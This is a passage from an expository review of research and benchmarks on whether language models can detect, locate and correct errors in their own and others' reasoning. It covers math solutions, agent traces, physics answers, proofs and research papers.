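Explaining the error helped more in Blocksworld than in the Game of 24, although Stechly and colleagues write that the kinds of feedback differed very little. Naming the first error in a Blocksworld plan raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh attempts. This may be because a plan with one impossible move can often be repaired, whereas learning that an expression equals 12 does little to help find one that equals 24.

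Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a checker on solutions they knew to be right or wrong. They count an accepted solution as a positive, but for a reviewer a positive usually means a solution flagged as wrong, so the table converts their figures to that definition.

| Task | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 0.84 |
| Graph colouring | 93.5% | 4.2% | 0.49 |
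| Blocksworld | 81.4% | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 99.5% | 2.9% | 0.51 |

The Blocksworld row is approximate because the paper's error counts don't match the overall accuracy it reports for that task. GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Its accuracy was still 72% and 80%, but only because most of the solutions were wrong. Its balanced accuracy was no better than guessing.

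In the Game of 24, GPT-4 was a fairly good checker, but checking its own work didn't help. This is probably because the loop stops at the first answer GPT-4 accepts, and it accepted about 10% of wrong answers. If those mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 15 wrong answers about 81% of the time. A checker that looks accurate on single answers can therefore accept too many wrong ones when used repeatedly.

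*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, a 2023 study of planning, also attributed poor results to the model's weak checking. But *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result on Blocksworld with models from 2024. With no outside checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller model, did not improve on this task.

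Bohnet and colleagues wrote a prompt that stated what must be true before each move and what the move changes. They had the model check the moves in order, keeping track of where the blocks were. When they took a majority vote of five such checks, the results came close to those with a perfect checker. The models were newer than GPT-4, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement, but the earlier failure clearly wasn't a fixed limit. Stav and colleagues' results on satisfiability, a problem closely related to graph colouring, support the same conclusion.

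These results fit the conditions for self-correction that Kamoi and colleagues identified in work published up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A model that has listed politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately. They also found that correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on large sets of critiques, often more than 100,000 examples. They conclude that the bottleneck is producing good feedback and that models can use it once they have it. Stechly and colleagues' results support the first claim better than the second, because on three of their four tasks GPT-4 gained little from accurate explanations.

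### The same error in two places

A model may also fail to correct an error that it has the knowledge to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same wrong answer either in the model's own response, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies. It uses three sets of errors, the simplest of which, SCLI5, includes answers such as "3" to "What is 1 + 1?" GSM8K-SC contains reasoning errors that another model planted in solutions to grade-school math problems. PRM800K-SC contains errors that occurred naturally in model-written solutions to harder math problems.

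The table gives the average percentage of cases in which models without reasoning training went on to reach the right answer. For the middle column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own response.

| Set of errors | Items | In the model's response | In its response, plus "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
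| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of a model's accuracy when the error is in its own response to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer in 20% of cases when the error is its own and in 80% when it is the user's, its blind spot is 75%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy between the two conditions, not the share of errors that models miss.

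The effect also appeared in larger models and outside mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. On the swapped-object puzzles from BIG-Bench Mistake, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 99.6% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 9.6% when the error was in its own response.

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models clearly had much of the knowledge they needed. But every item contained an error, and "Wait" hints at one, so the experiment can't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer. The scoring also covers only the final answer, not whether the model identified the error.

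The two conditions also differ in whether a correction is expected. A correction is the natural reply when a user states that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence ends the model's own response, the model hasn't been asked to review anything and may stop there. Stopping leaves the error uncorrected, but it doesn't show that the model judged the answer to be right. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears, so he limits his claims to the text's role in the conversation.

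Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, are rare in ordinary sets of example answers. The median example has none, compared with 30 and 170 in two sets of solutions written by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the model also got worse at handling errors in the user's message on two of the three test sets. But most of the drop was real, with accuracy on GSM8K-SC rising from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own response.

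Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, the blind spot was −3.1% for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compared with 68.9% for the Llama model it started from. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the blind spot in models that reason at length before answering.

Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and showed each model its own errors in a user's message, as if someone else had made them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. But about nine in ten errors went uncorrected even when presented as someone else's, so lack of knowledge may well have been the larger obstacle for these models.

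### Whether models go easy on their own work

Tsui's models could ignore the error. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, instead asked ten models for an explicit judgement. In the part of the study on correctness, a model wrote a fix for a real software problem and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same response, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message. The researchers then ran software tests to see which fixes worked.

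AUROC measures the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a failing one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. The ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, so the leniency was greatest for the fixes a reviewer should reject. A score of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging code without running it, and the failing fixes may have been unusually easy to spot.

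Telling the model that it had written the text made little difference. The bias came mainly from the text's place in the conversation. It was strongest when the model had written the text itself, and weaker or absent when the researchers put someone else's work in the model's turn. A test that uses other people's texts can therefore overstate how well a model will review its own.

Earlier studies found that models prefer their own answers when choosing between several. Khullar and colleagues point out that this preference could be reasonable if a stronger model's answers are better. Their design avoids this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only its presentation.

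More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's results for reasoning models, but the tasks differ. Tsui planted an error and let the model continue, while Khullar and colleagues asked the model to rate work it had already finished. A model can be good at changing course partway through a solution and still rate the result too generously.

A user can avoid much of this bias by pasting the text into a new conversation, but the model will still lack any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the text.

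### How much the artificial tasks matter

Tyen and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are artificial and unrealistic. They chose these puzzles so that people would agree on where each mistake was. A model's failure to find a missing word in a sorted list is weak evidence that it would fail with a policy memo, because what is easy for a person and what is easy for a model can differ a lot. Sorting words and matching brackets depend on single characters, which language models handle awkwardly because they process text in larger chunks. A model could fail at both and still notice that a memo assumes what it should argue for.

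More realistic studies support part of the finding. Khullar and colleagues tested software problems from real projects and found the leniency there too. The gap between guided and unguided revision in RefineBench also fits, but it is weaker evidence because the guidance revealed grading criteria.

The artificiality of these tasks matters more for the claim that errors are easy to fix once found. In a sorting puzzle, the rules determine the right next step, so a model that returns to the mistaken step has a good chance of correcting it. In the bridge memo, if a reviewer tells the official that a higher premium doesn't show the bridge is wearing out, the official has to commission an inspection, find other evidence or drop the claim. The memo doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

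## Tests on step-by-step solutions with labelled errors

Tyen and colleagues could get near-perfect agreement on the mistakes in their puzzles because fixed rules determine whether a list is in order. Labelling a solution to an olympiad problem takes an expert, and experts often disagree. Several groups have still collected such labels because researchers can use them to test error-finding separately from revision. A model reads a finished solution and identifies the first wrong step, which the researchers compare with the experts' label.

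### How ProcessBench works

Zheng and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2024 with ProcessBench. They took problems from four sets, ranging from grade-school GSM8K to olympiad-level Omni-MATH, and had twelve open models solve them, so the errors are natural. Because the models varied in how much reasoning they put in each paragraph, the researchers had a language model divide each solution into steps of similar size without changing the wording. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

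Three people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them, and the solution stayed in the test only if three people gave the same label. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions and kept 3,400. They showed the annotators a reference solution for each problem, because even experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve it.

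The discarded solutions were mostly those where mathematicians disagreed about where the error was. Scores on the rest may therefore overstate how well a model would do on ordinary work of the same difficulty.

ProcessBench's annotators marked only the first error, since people can disagree about whether a later step that follows from it is also wrong. They didn't record the type of error, because Zheng and colleagues thought the categories were too hard to apply. The benchmark therefore can't be used to tell whether a model that catches arithmetic slips also catches hidden assumptions.

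Many solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step, including more than half of those on the hardest problems. In the table, the third column covers flawed solutions that stayed in the test, and the last two columns give the scores of two OpenAI models.

| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed on the error | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
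| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 53.5 | 82.4 |

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

The table uses F1 scores as Zheng and colleagues define them, and a model gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini named the right step in 74.8% of flawed solutions and passed 91.7% of sound ones, for an F1 score of 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / (74.8 + 91.7) = 82.4. Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 96.3% of sound solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors. Its F1 score is 31.7, whereas an ordinary average would be 57.7, so a model can't score well by approving nearly everything.

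In 2024, o1-mini averaged 87.9 across the four sets and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, averaged 71.5. Both o1-mini and QwQ are reasoning models, and both outscored GPT-4o, which suggests that long chains of thought help a model check someone else's work as well as produce its own.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the same test. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. Reasoning helped small models most. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1 to 73.6, but Gemini's only from 83.4 to 84.4.

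None of these models matched o1-mini's 2024 score, which is surprising because they solve much harder problems. Differences in procedure may explain part of this. Llama-3.3-70B, which both groups tested, scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote of eight responses and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three runs. The labels may also limit how high a careful model can score. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels are probably wrong, and a model loses credit if it finds a real error before the labelled one. The lack of progress on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped getting better at finding errors.

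Scores are lower outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic and had three people label each one. Gemini 3.8 Flash again did best, but its average was 64.4, about 20 points below its score on ProcessBench. It scored 75.6 on inductive reasoning, 56.5 on chemistry and 50.1 on deductive reasoning.

Part of this drop may come from the length of the solutions, since longer ones have more steps to choose between. They average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, and the deductive ones average 21.1. The annotators also had bachelor's degrees rather than doctorates, so their labels may be less reliable. But the pattern held for every model Sun and colleagues tested, which is a good reason not to assume that a score on mathematics applies elsewhere.

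Sun and colleagues also recorded the type of each error. Without its reasoning mode, Gemini missed 32.9% of errors based on false background knowledge, but only 20.5% of steps that contradicted facts in the problem. This makes sense, because a contradiction can be found by checking the step against the problem, whereas a false premise about the world can be consistent with the rest of the text. GPT-5.5, also without reasoning, instead flagged steps too early, marking one before the labelled error in 41.7% of flawed solutions.

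### Labelling every step and finding the first error

ProcessBench gives one label per solution, so it can't show how well a model judges the other steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels every step in 1,000 records of agents at work. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1), and agreed on 89.1% of them.

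The neutral label covers reasonable attempts that make no progress, such as opening a web page that has gone offline. When the agent makes an error, Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

They then asked 20 models to label the steps and computed two scores. Step accuracy is the share of all step labels that match the human ones. First-error accuracy is the share of records in which the model and the annotators put their first −1 on the same step, or in which neither used −1.

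| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2% | 46.0% |

The best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or recognised that there was none, in only 65.8% of records. First-error accuracy was lower than step accuracy for 19 of the 20 models, and the exception, a very small Llama model, did badly on both. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes many later ones, and that the later mistakes are easier to spot than the step that caused them.

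This explanation is plausible, but some gap would appear even if first errors were no harder to recognise than others. To find an error at step 4, a model must correctly judge three sound steps and then the wrong one. If it judged each step correctly 81.6% of the time, independently, it would find the error only 44% of the time. The labelling rule also raises step accuracy for any model that notices a task has gone badly wrong, because long runs of steps then share the same label. The result shows that a model can label most steps correctly and still often fail to find the first error, but not how much of that failure comes from the first error being hard to recognise.

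Step accuracy also differs from detection, which only requires a model to say whether a text contains an error. Detection and location scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same yes-or-no verdicts, as in the physics study described below.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

An error can look fine where it occurs. In the bridge memo, the official's figure of 10,000 vehicles doesn't look wrong by itself. Suppose a later step cited an inspection that found the bridge carrying 80% of the traffic it was designed for. Since 12,000 is 80% of 15,000, the inspection would contradict the official's figure. Someone reading in order would notice the contradiction only on reaching the inspection, and might conclude that the inspection was the mistake.

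Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that many automatic reviewers misidentify where an error began. These reviewers check each step against the problem and the earlier steps, stop at the first step that fails, and report it as the source of the error.

Their method, called PRO, checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the earlier text supports the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. An ordinary reviewer stops at the first step that fails the incoming check. PRO stops at the first step that fails either check, so it can stop earlier than the ordinary reviewer but never later.

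The outgoing check covers only the next step, so it would miss the wrong figure in the bridge memo if the inspection came several steps later. PRO therefore also searches for the source of the error. When it finds a suspicious step, it splits the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. If the problem persists, a language model proposes up to five steps in the whole text that might have caused it. PRO rewrites each one, tests whether the new version fits its surroundings, and uses the results to pick the most likely source.

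Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, which checks steps only in order, on a number puzzle whose length they could vary. Half of the solutions contained an error they had planted. Both methods used Llama-3.3-70B.

| Puzzle size | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

PRO's advantage grew as the puzzles got longer, as one would expect if errors can carry through more steps before they show. But its own score also fell by more than 40 points, so tracing errors back to their source solves only a small part of the problem with long chains.

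The evidence from natural errors is much weaker. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO's F1 score minus GoV's ranged from −0.2 to +1.1 points across four models, calculated from the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report. GSM8K solutions average about five steps, which may be too few for symptoms to appear far from the errors that cause them. On medical reasoning with planted errors, the share of errors that PRO located was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than GoV's, but PRO also wrongly flagged more sound solutions with every model.

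Later steps can also show that a step that looks wrong is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested reviewers that judge each step without seeing later ones. These reviewers located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, placed it on the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. When the reviewers could see the later steps, the share placed on the wrong step fell to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

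### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Researchers who have labelled solutions usually have the correct answers too, and many evaluations give those answers to the reviewing model. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked whether having the answers makes the model better at checking reasoning or only lets it compare conclusions.

The test uses physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, except those that came with answer options, needed only recall or had no single defensible answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to the remaining 79 questions, which gave 237 solutions with natural errors.

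Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 and debated their labels. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. In the final labels, 130 solutions are sound, 83 have a wrong step and a wrong answer, and 24 have a wrong step but reach the right answer.

A step counted as wrong if it made a false claim about the problem, physics, mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. Plausible but unsupported claims and omitted proofs didn't count as errors. The test therefore leaves out the unsupported assumptions that someone reviewing a policy memo would want to catch.

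Eight models that had not helped with the main labelling then reviewed the solutions. Without the correct answer, they did as follows.

| Reviewing model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
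| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall because it flagged almost every solution, and it did barely better than guessing. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, caught nearly three quarters of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the sound ones. About 94% of its flags were correct on this set, where 45% of solutions are flawed. If one solution in 20 were flawed and its recall and specificity stayed the same, only about half of its flags would be correct.

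The models were much worse at saying where the error was. On average, they flagged 61.9% of the flawed solutions but named the exact step in only 26.1%, so more than half of their correct verdicts came with the wrong location or none. Both percentages come from the same verdicts, which makes them cleaner evidence than AgentProcessBench's results that locating an error is harder than detecting one.

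### What the correct answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models the correct answer. One version described it as an unverified proposal, and another said it was known to be correct but warned that faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.637 with no answer, 0.712 when the answer was described as unverified and 0.796 when it was described as correct. The score for locating errors exactly rose less, from 0.261 with no answer to 0.379 when the answer was described as correct.

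Almost all of the gain in recall came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 0.299. For solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), which is no evidence of a gain and too uncertain to establish a loss.

The overall score can be misleading because a program could score well without reading any of the reasoning. A program that flagged a solution whenever its final answer differed from the correct one would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 with right answers but wrong steps, and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, well above the models' average when they were given the correct answer.

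Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution's text the same and changed only the answer they supplied. A reviewer that is checking the argument should reach much the same verdict after this change.

They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than when the models were given the true answer and 0.389 lower than when they were given no answer, so the lack of the true answer explains only part of the drop.

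In 177 cases, a model correctly identified the wrong step without being given an answer. When given a false answer, the models approved 98 (55%) of these same solutions, compared with only two when given the true answer.

The researchers also tried the reverse swap. For 50 sound solutions, they supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model located the error in the middle of the reasoning, not in the conclusion. It had apparently inferred that there was an error and then picked a step to flag.

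Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a guaranteed answer isn't irrational. A student who believes the textbook's answer has good reason to doubt an objection to a solution that reaches it. But the reviewers' task was to find the first false step, and they failed at it when they named a fault in sound reasoning, even if the supplied answer caused the mistake. The experiment is strong evidence that a reviewer's verdict on an argument depends heavily on what it believes about the conclusion. Gemini and Fable did fairly well when they weren't given an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can't check arguments.

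Models that were better reviewers were still misled by the false answer. Fable flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when it was given no answer and 19.2% when it was given the false one, and Gemini's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. A model could also be given a false answer by accident, since the researchers judged the official answers to 16 of the 99 exam questions they read closely to be wrong or physically defective.

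### How much the physics study can bear

The 24 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step most closely resemble arguments that reach an acceptable conclusion through bad reasoning, but they are few and most of their errors are minor. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or was later corrected in the solution. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip that didn't affect the requested result. Only two solutions had a serious gap in the argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to fall too.

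A reviewer could reasonably think that many of these errors weren't worth mentioning. The lead author also had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases. The finding that the correct answer doesn't help with such solutions is therefore tentative. The answer-swap result is better supported, because the main comparison used solutions with wrong final answers, and the physicists and the labelling models agreed about final answers in 95.6% of cases.

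The location scores depend on human labels, and people often disagree about which step contains the error. In a pilot, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step. Counting labels one step apart as agreement raised the last figure to 64.3%. People, like models, find it easier to detect an error than to locate it, and some of the models' apparent misses must reflect doubtful labels.

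But doubtful labels can't explain all the misses. On 19 solutions, the physicists, the labelling models and the final decision all picked the same step, so these are probably among the clearest errors in the set. The eight reviewers still named that step only 38.2% of the time when they weren't given the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues also showed the models one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. The models' rate of locating the error exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that later steps help. But the models also had to give a separate verdict on every step, so hiding the later steps may not be the only cause.

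### Grading proofs

A proof problem gives the statement to be proved, so a grader has to judge the argument instead of comparing final answers. *RefGrader* (2025) tested models as graders on 90 solutions to competition problems by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its authors graded each solution from 1 to 4 and marked the errors in it. They report that models reliably flagged incorrect solutions, even when the errors were subtle, but misjudged how much partial credit to give. Partial credit depends on how serious an error is, which a yes-or-no test doesn't measure.

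*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a grading test in which a model is given only a problem and a model-written proof. The model must assign one of four grades, corresponding to human marks of 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0 out of 7. The paper describes the test as quite challenging. Its automatic grader for a related set of problems does better, but it also receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between automatic and human marks on those problems, but warns that automatic marks can be less accurate for AI-written proofs.

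Combining scores from many proofs also hides errors on individual ones. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* notes that its evaluation of the automatic grader adds up scores over 30 problems. If a grader were typically off by two marks on each proof, in random directions, its average over 30 proofs would typically be off by only about 2/√30, or 0.4 marks. Such a grader could rank models well and still be unreliable for judging whether a particular proof is right.

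Better grading methods tend to rely on the same outside help. The method in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) brought all the tested models' grades closer to those of human experts, but it needs both a marking scheme and a reference proof. The authors say this is reasonable for olympiads, where organisers write both, but not for peer review of a new theorem.

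## Tests on long expert texts and research papers

Unlike a solution with a few numbered steps, a research paper can contain hundreds of claims in its text, tables and appendices, so a reviewer has to decide which to check. Reviewers of policy memos face the same problem, although the errors that researchers have managed to label in papers are mostly technical.

### Long answers annotated by experts

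*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed and sound answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. The answers in law, surgery and Lojban are 10 to 13 sentences long, and experts labelled every sentence. The errors in the medical exam answers are models' own mistakes. Experts or models wrote many of the other errors on purpose.

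The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to say whether each answer or sentence was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. A Claude model then judged whether the description matched the expert's. The table shows the percentage of flaws that the best model and the human experts described correctly.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80.4% | 34.4% |
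| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The human scores are a weak standard. The 34.4% score on exam answers comes from a single clinician, while several had worked on the labels. The surgery score comes from a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences.

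The task in the last row resembles deciding whether to trust a model's critique. Each argument has the right conclusion about whether a program works but a bad reason for it, and even the best model explained the problem only two times in five. Experts also often disagreed with each other on this task, so some labels may be unreliable.

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4, but it named the actual error less often. Recchia and colleagues report detection as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with sound answers as the positives, which makes the scores look better than they are. The best model scored 0.80 on the science questions, but a model that called every solution sound would have scored 0.67.

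OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was usually the best at describing errors and was the only model to match the human expert on Lojban. Claude models did well on law, where GPT-4o and o3-mini did very poorly. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest on several tasks.

Recchia and colleagues want this spread because they built the data for research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. A typical experiment tests whether a weak model can judge a stronger one's work with the help of a procedure such as debate. This requires a task that the weak model fails and the stronger one does better on, and experts who can say what the right judgement was.

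### Planting errors in research papers

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) built a test from 623 full research papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each listed the papers' key claims. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined it. The error had to be conceptual and detectable from the paper alone.

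A planted error can be easy to spot if, for example, the new sentence conflicts with the one after it, so the researchers let the models edit several passages to keep the paper coherent. A new instance of the model that inserted the errors removed edits that pointed out the error or only restated a limitation of the paper, along with errors it judged too easy. The researchers then gave it each altered paper, told it that someone had broken a claim, and discarded every error it found. They kept one error per paper, which left 713 papers.

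This filter makes the test much harder than a random set of planted errors, because it keeps only errors that a strong model has already missed once. GPT-5 rejected about 81% of its own valid errors as too easy. It found 53% of those that reached the last check, and Gemini found 47% of its own.

The reviewing models received each paper as a PDF and could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. A passage counts as a hit if a model judges that it matches the planted error, or if its similarity to a passage in the key exceeds 0.5, where

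similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage).

If two passages have 20 words each and differ in six, the similarity is 0.7. The limits on number and length stop a model from scoring by highlighting the whole paper. But a model can still get a hit by picking the right passage for the wrong reason, because the rule doesn't require an explanation.

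Xi and colleagues checked the errors and the scoring by hand. Annotators judged 110 of 118 sampled errors to be valid. The automatic score matched the annotators' judgment in 246 of 253 cases where two annotators agreed on whether a model had found the error.

The table gives the percentage of errors found within the first 1, 3, 6 and 10 passages.

| Model | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Passages usually returned |
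|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

The models score fairly close together with three passages. Much of the gap with ten arises because GPT-5 and DeepSeek listed more candidates than the others. Every model ranked the planted error first in fewer than a tenth of the papers, so someone who read only the top objection would nearly always miss it.

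GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, even though it had missed all of them during filtering. Looser scoring the second time explains part of this, but a single miss is weak evidence that a model can't find an error.

### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used real errors instead. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from 2024 or later with 91 errors that led to a correction or a retraction. The team found the errors in withdrawal notices and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers, and kept only those that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images and 18 are mismatched data.

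A model reads the paper with its figures and lists the errors it finds and their locations. It gets credit for an error only if the location matches the answer key and another model judges that its description and the key's refer to the same error. The table gives averages over eight runs for the four best models and the share of errors found at least once in four runs.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Found in one run | Found in four runs |
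|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 17.8% |

Duplicated images matter little for judging written reasoning. o3's recall was 34.6% on the 48 errors a reader can detect from the text alone.

Son and colleagues write that models rarely find the same errors again when they repeat the review. Gemini's results fit this description, but o3's fit it less well. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, and the runs were independent, o3 would have found about 56% of the errors in four runs. It found 37.8%, so it must have kept finding some errors and almost never found others. The same calculation gives 27.7% for Gemini, close to the 25.9% it found.

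Experts who read some of the models' false flags found that they contained mistakes like those a student might make. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture. In a withdrawn mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini objected only to the one section that the real gap didn't affect.

Newer models do better on part of this test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The tool splits a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones, then merges its reports and checks them against web searches.

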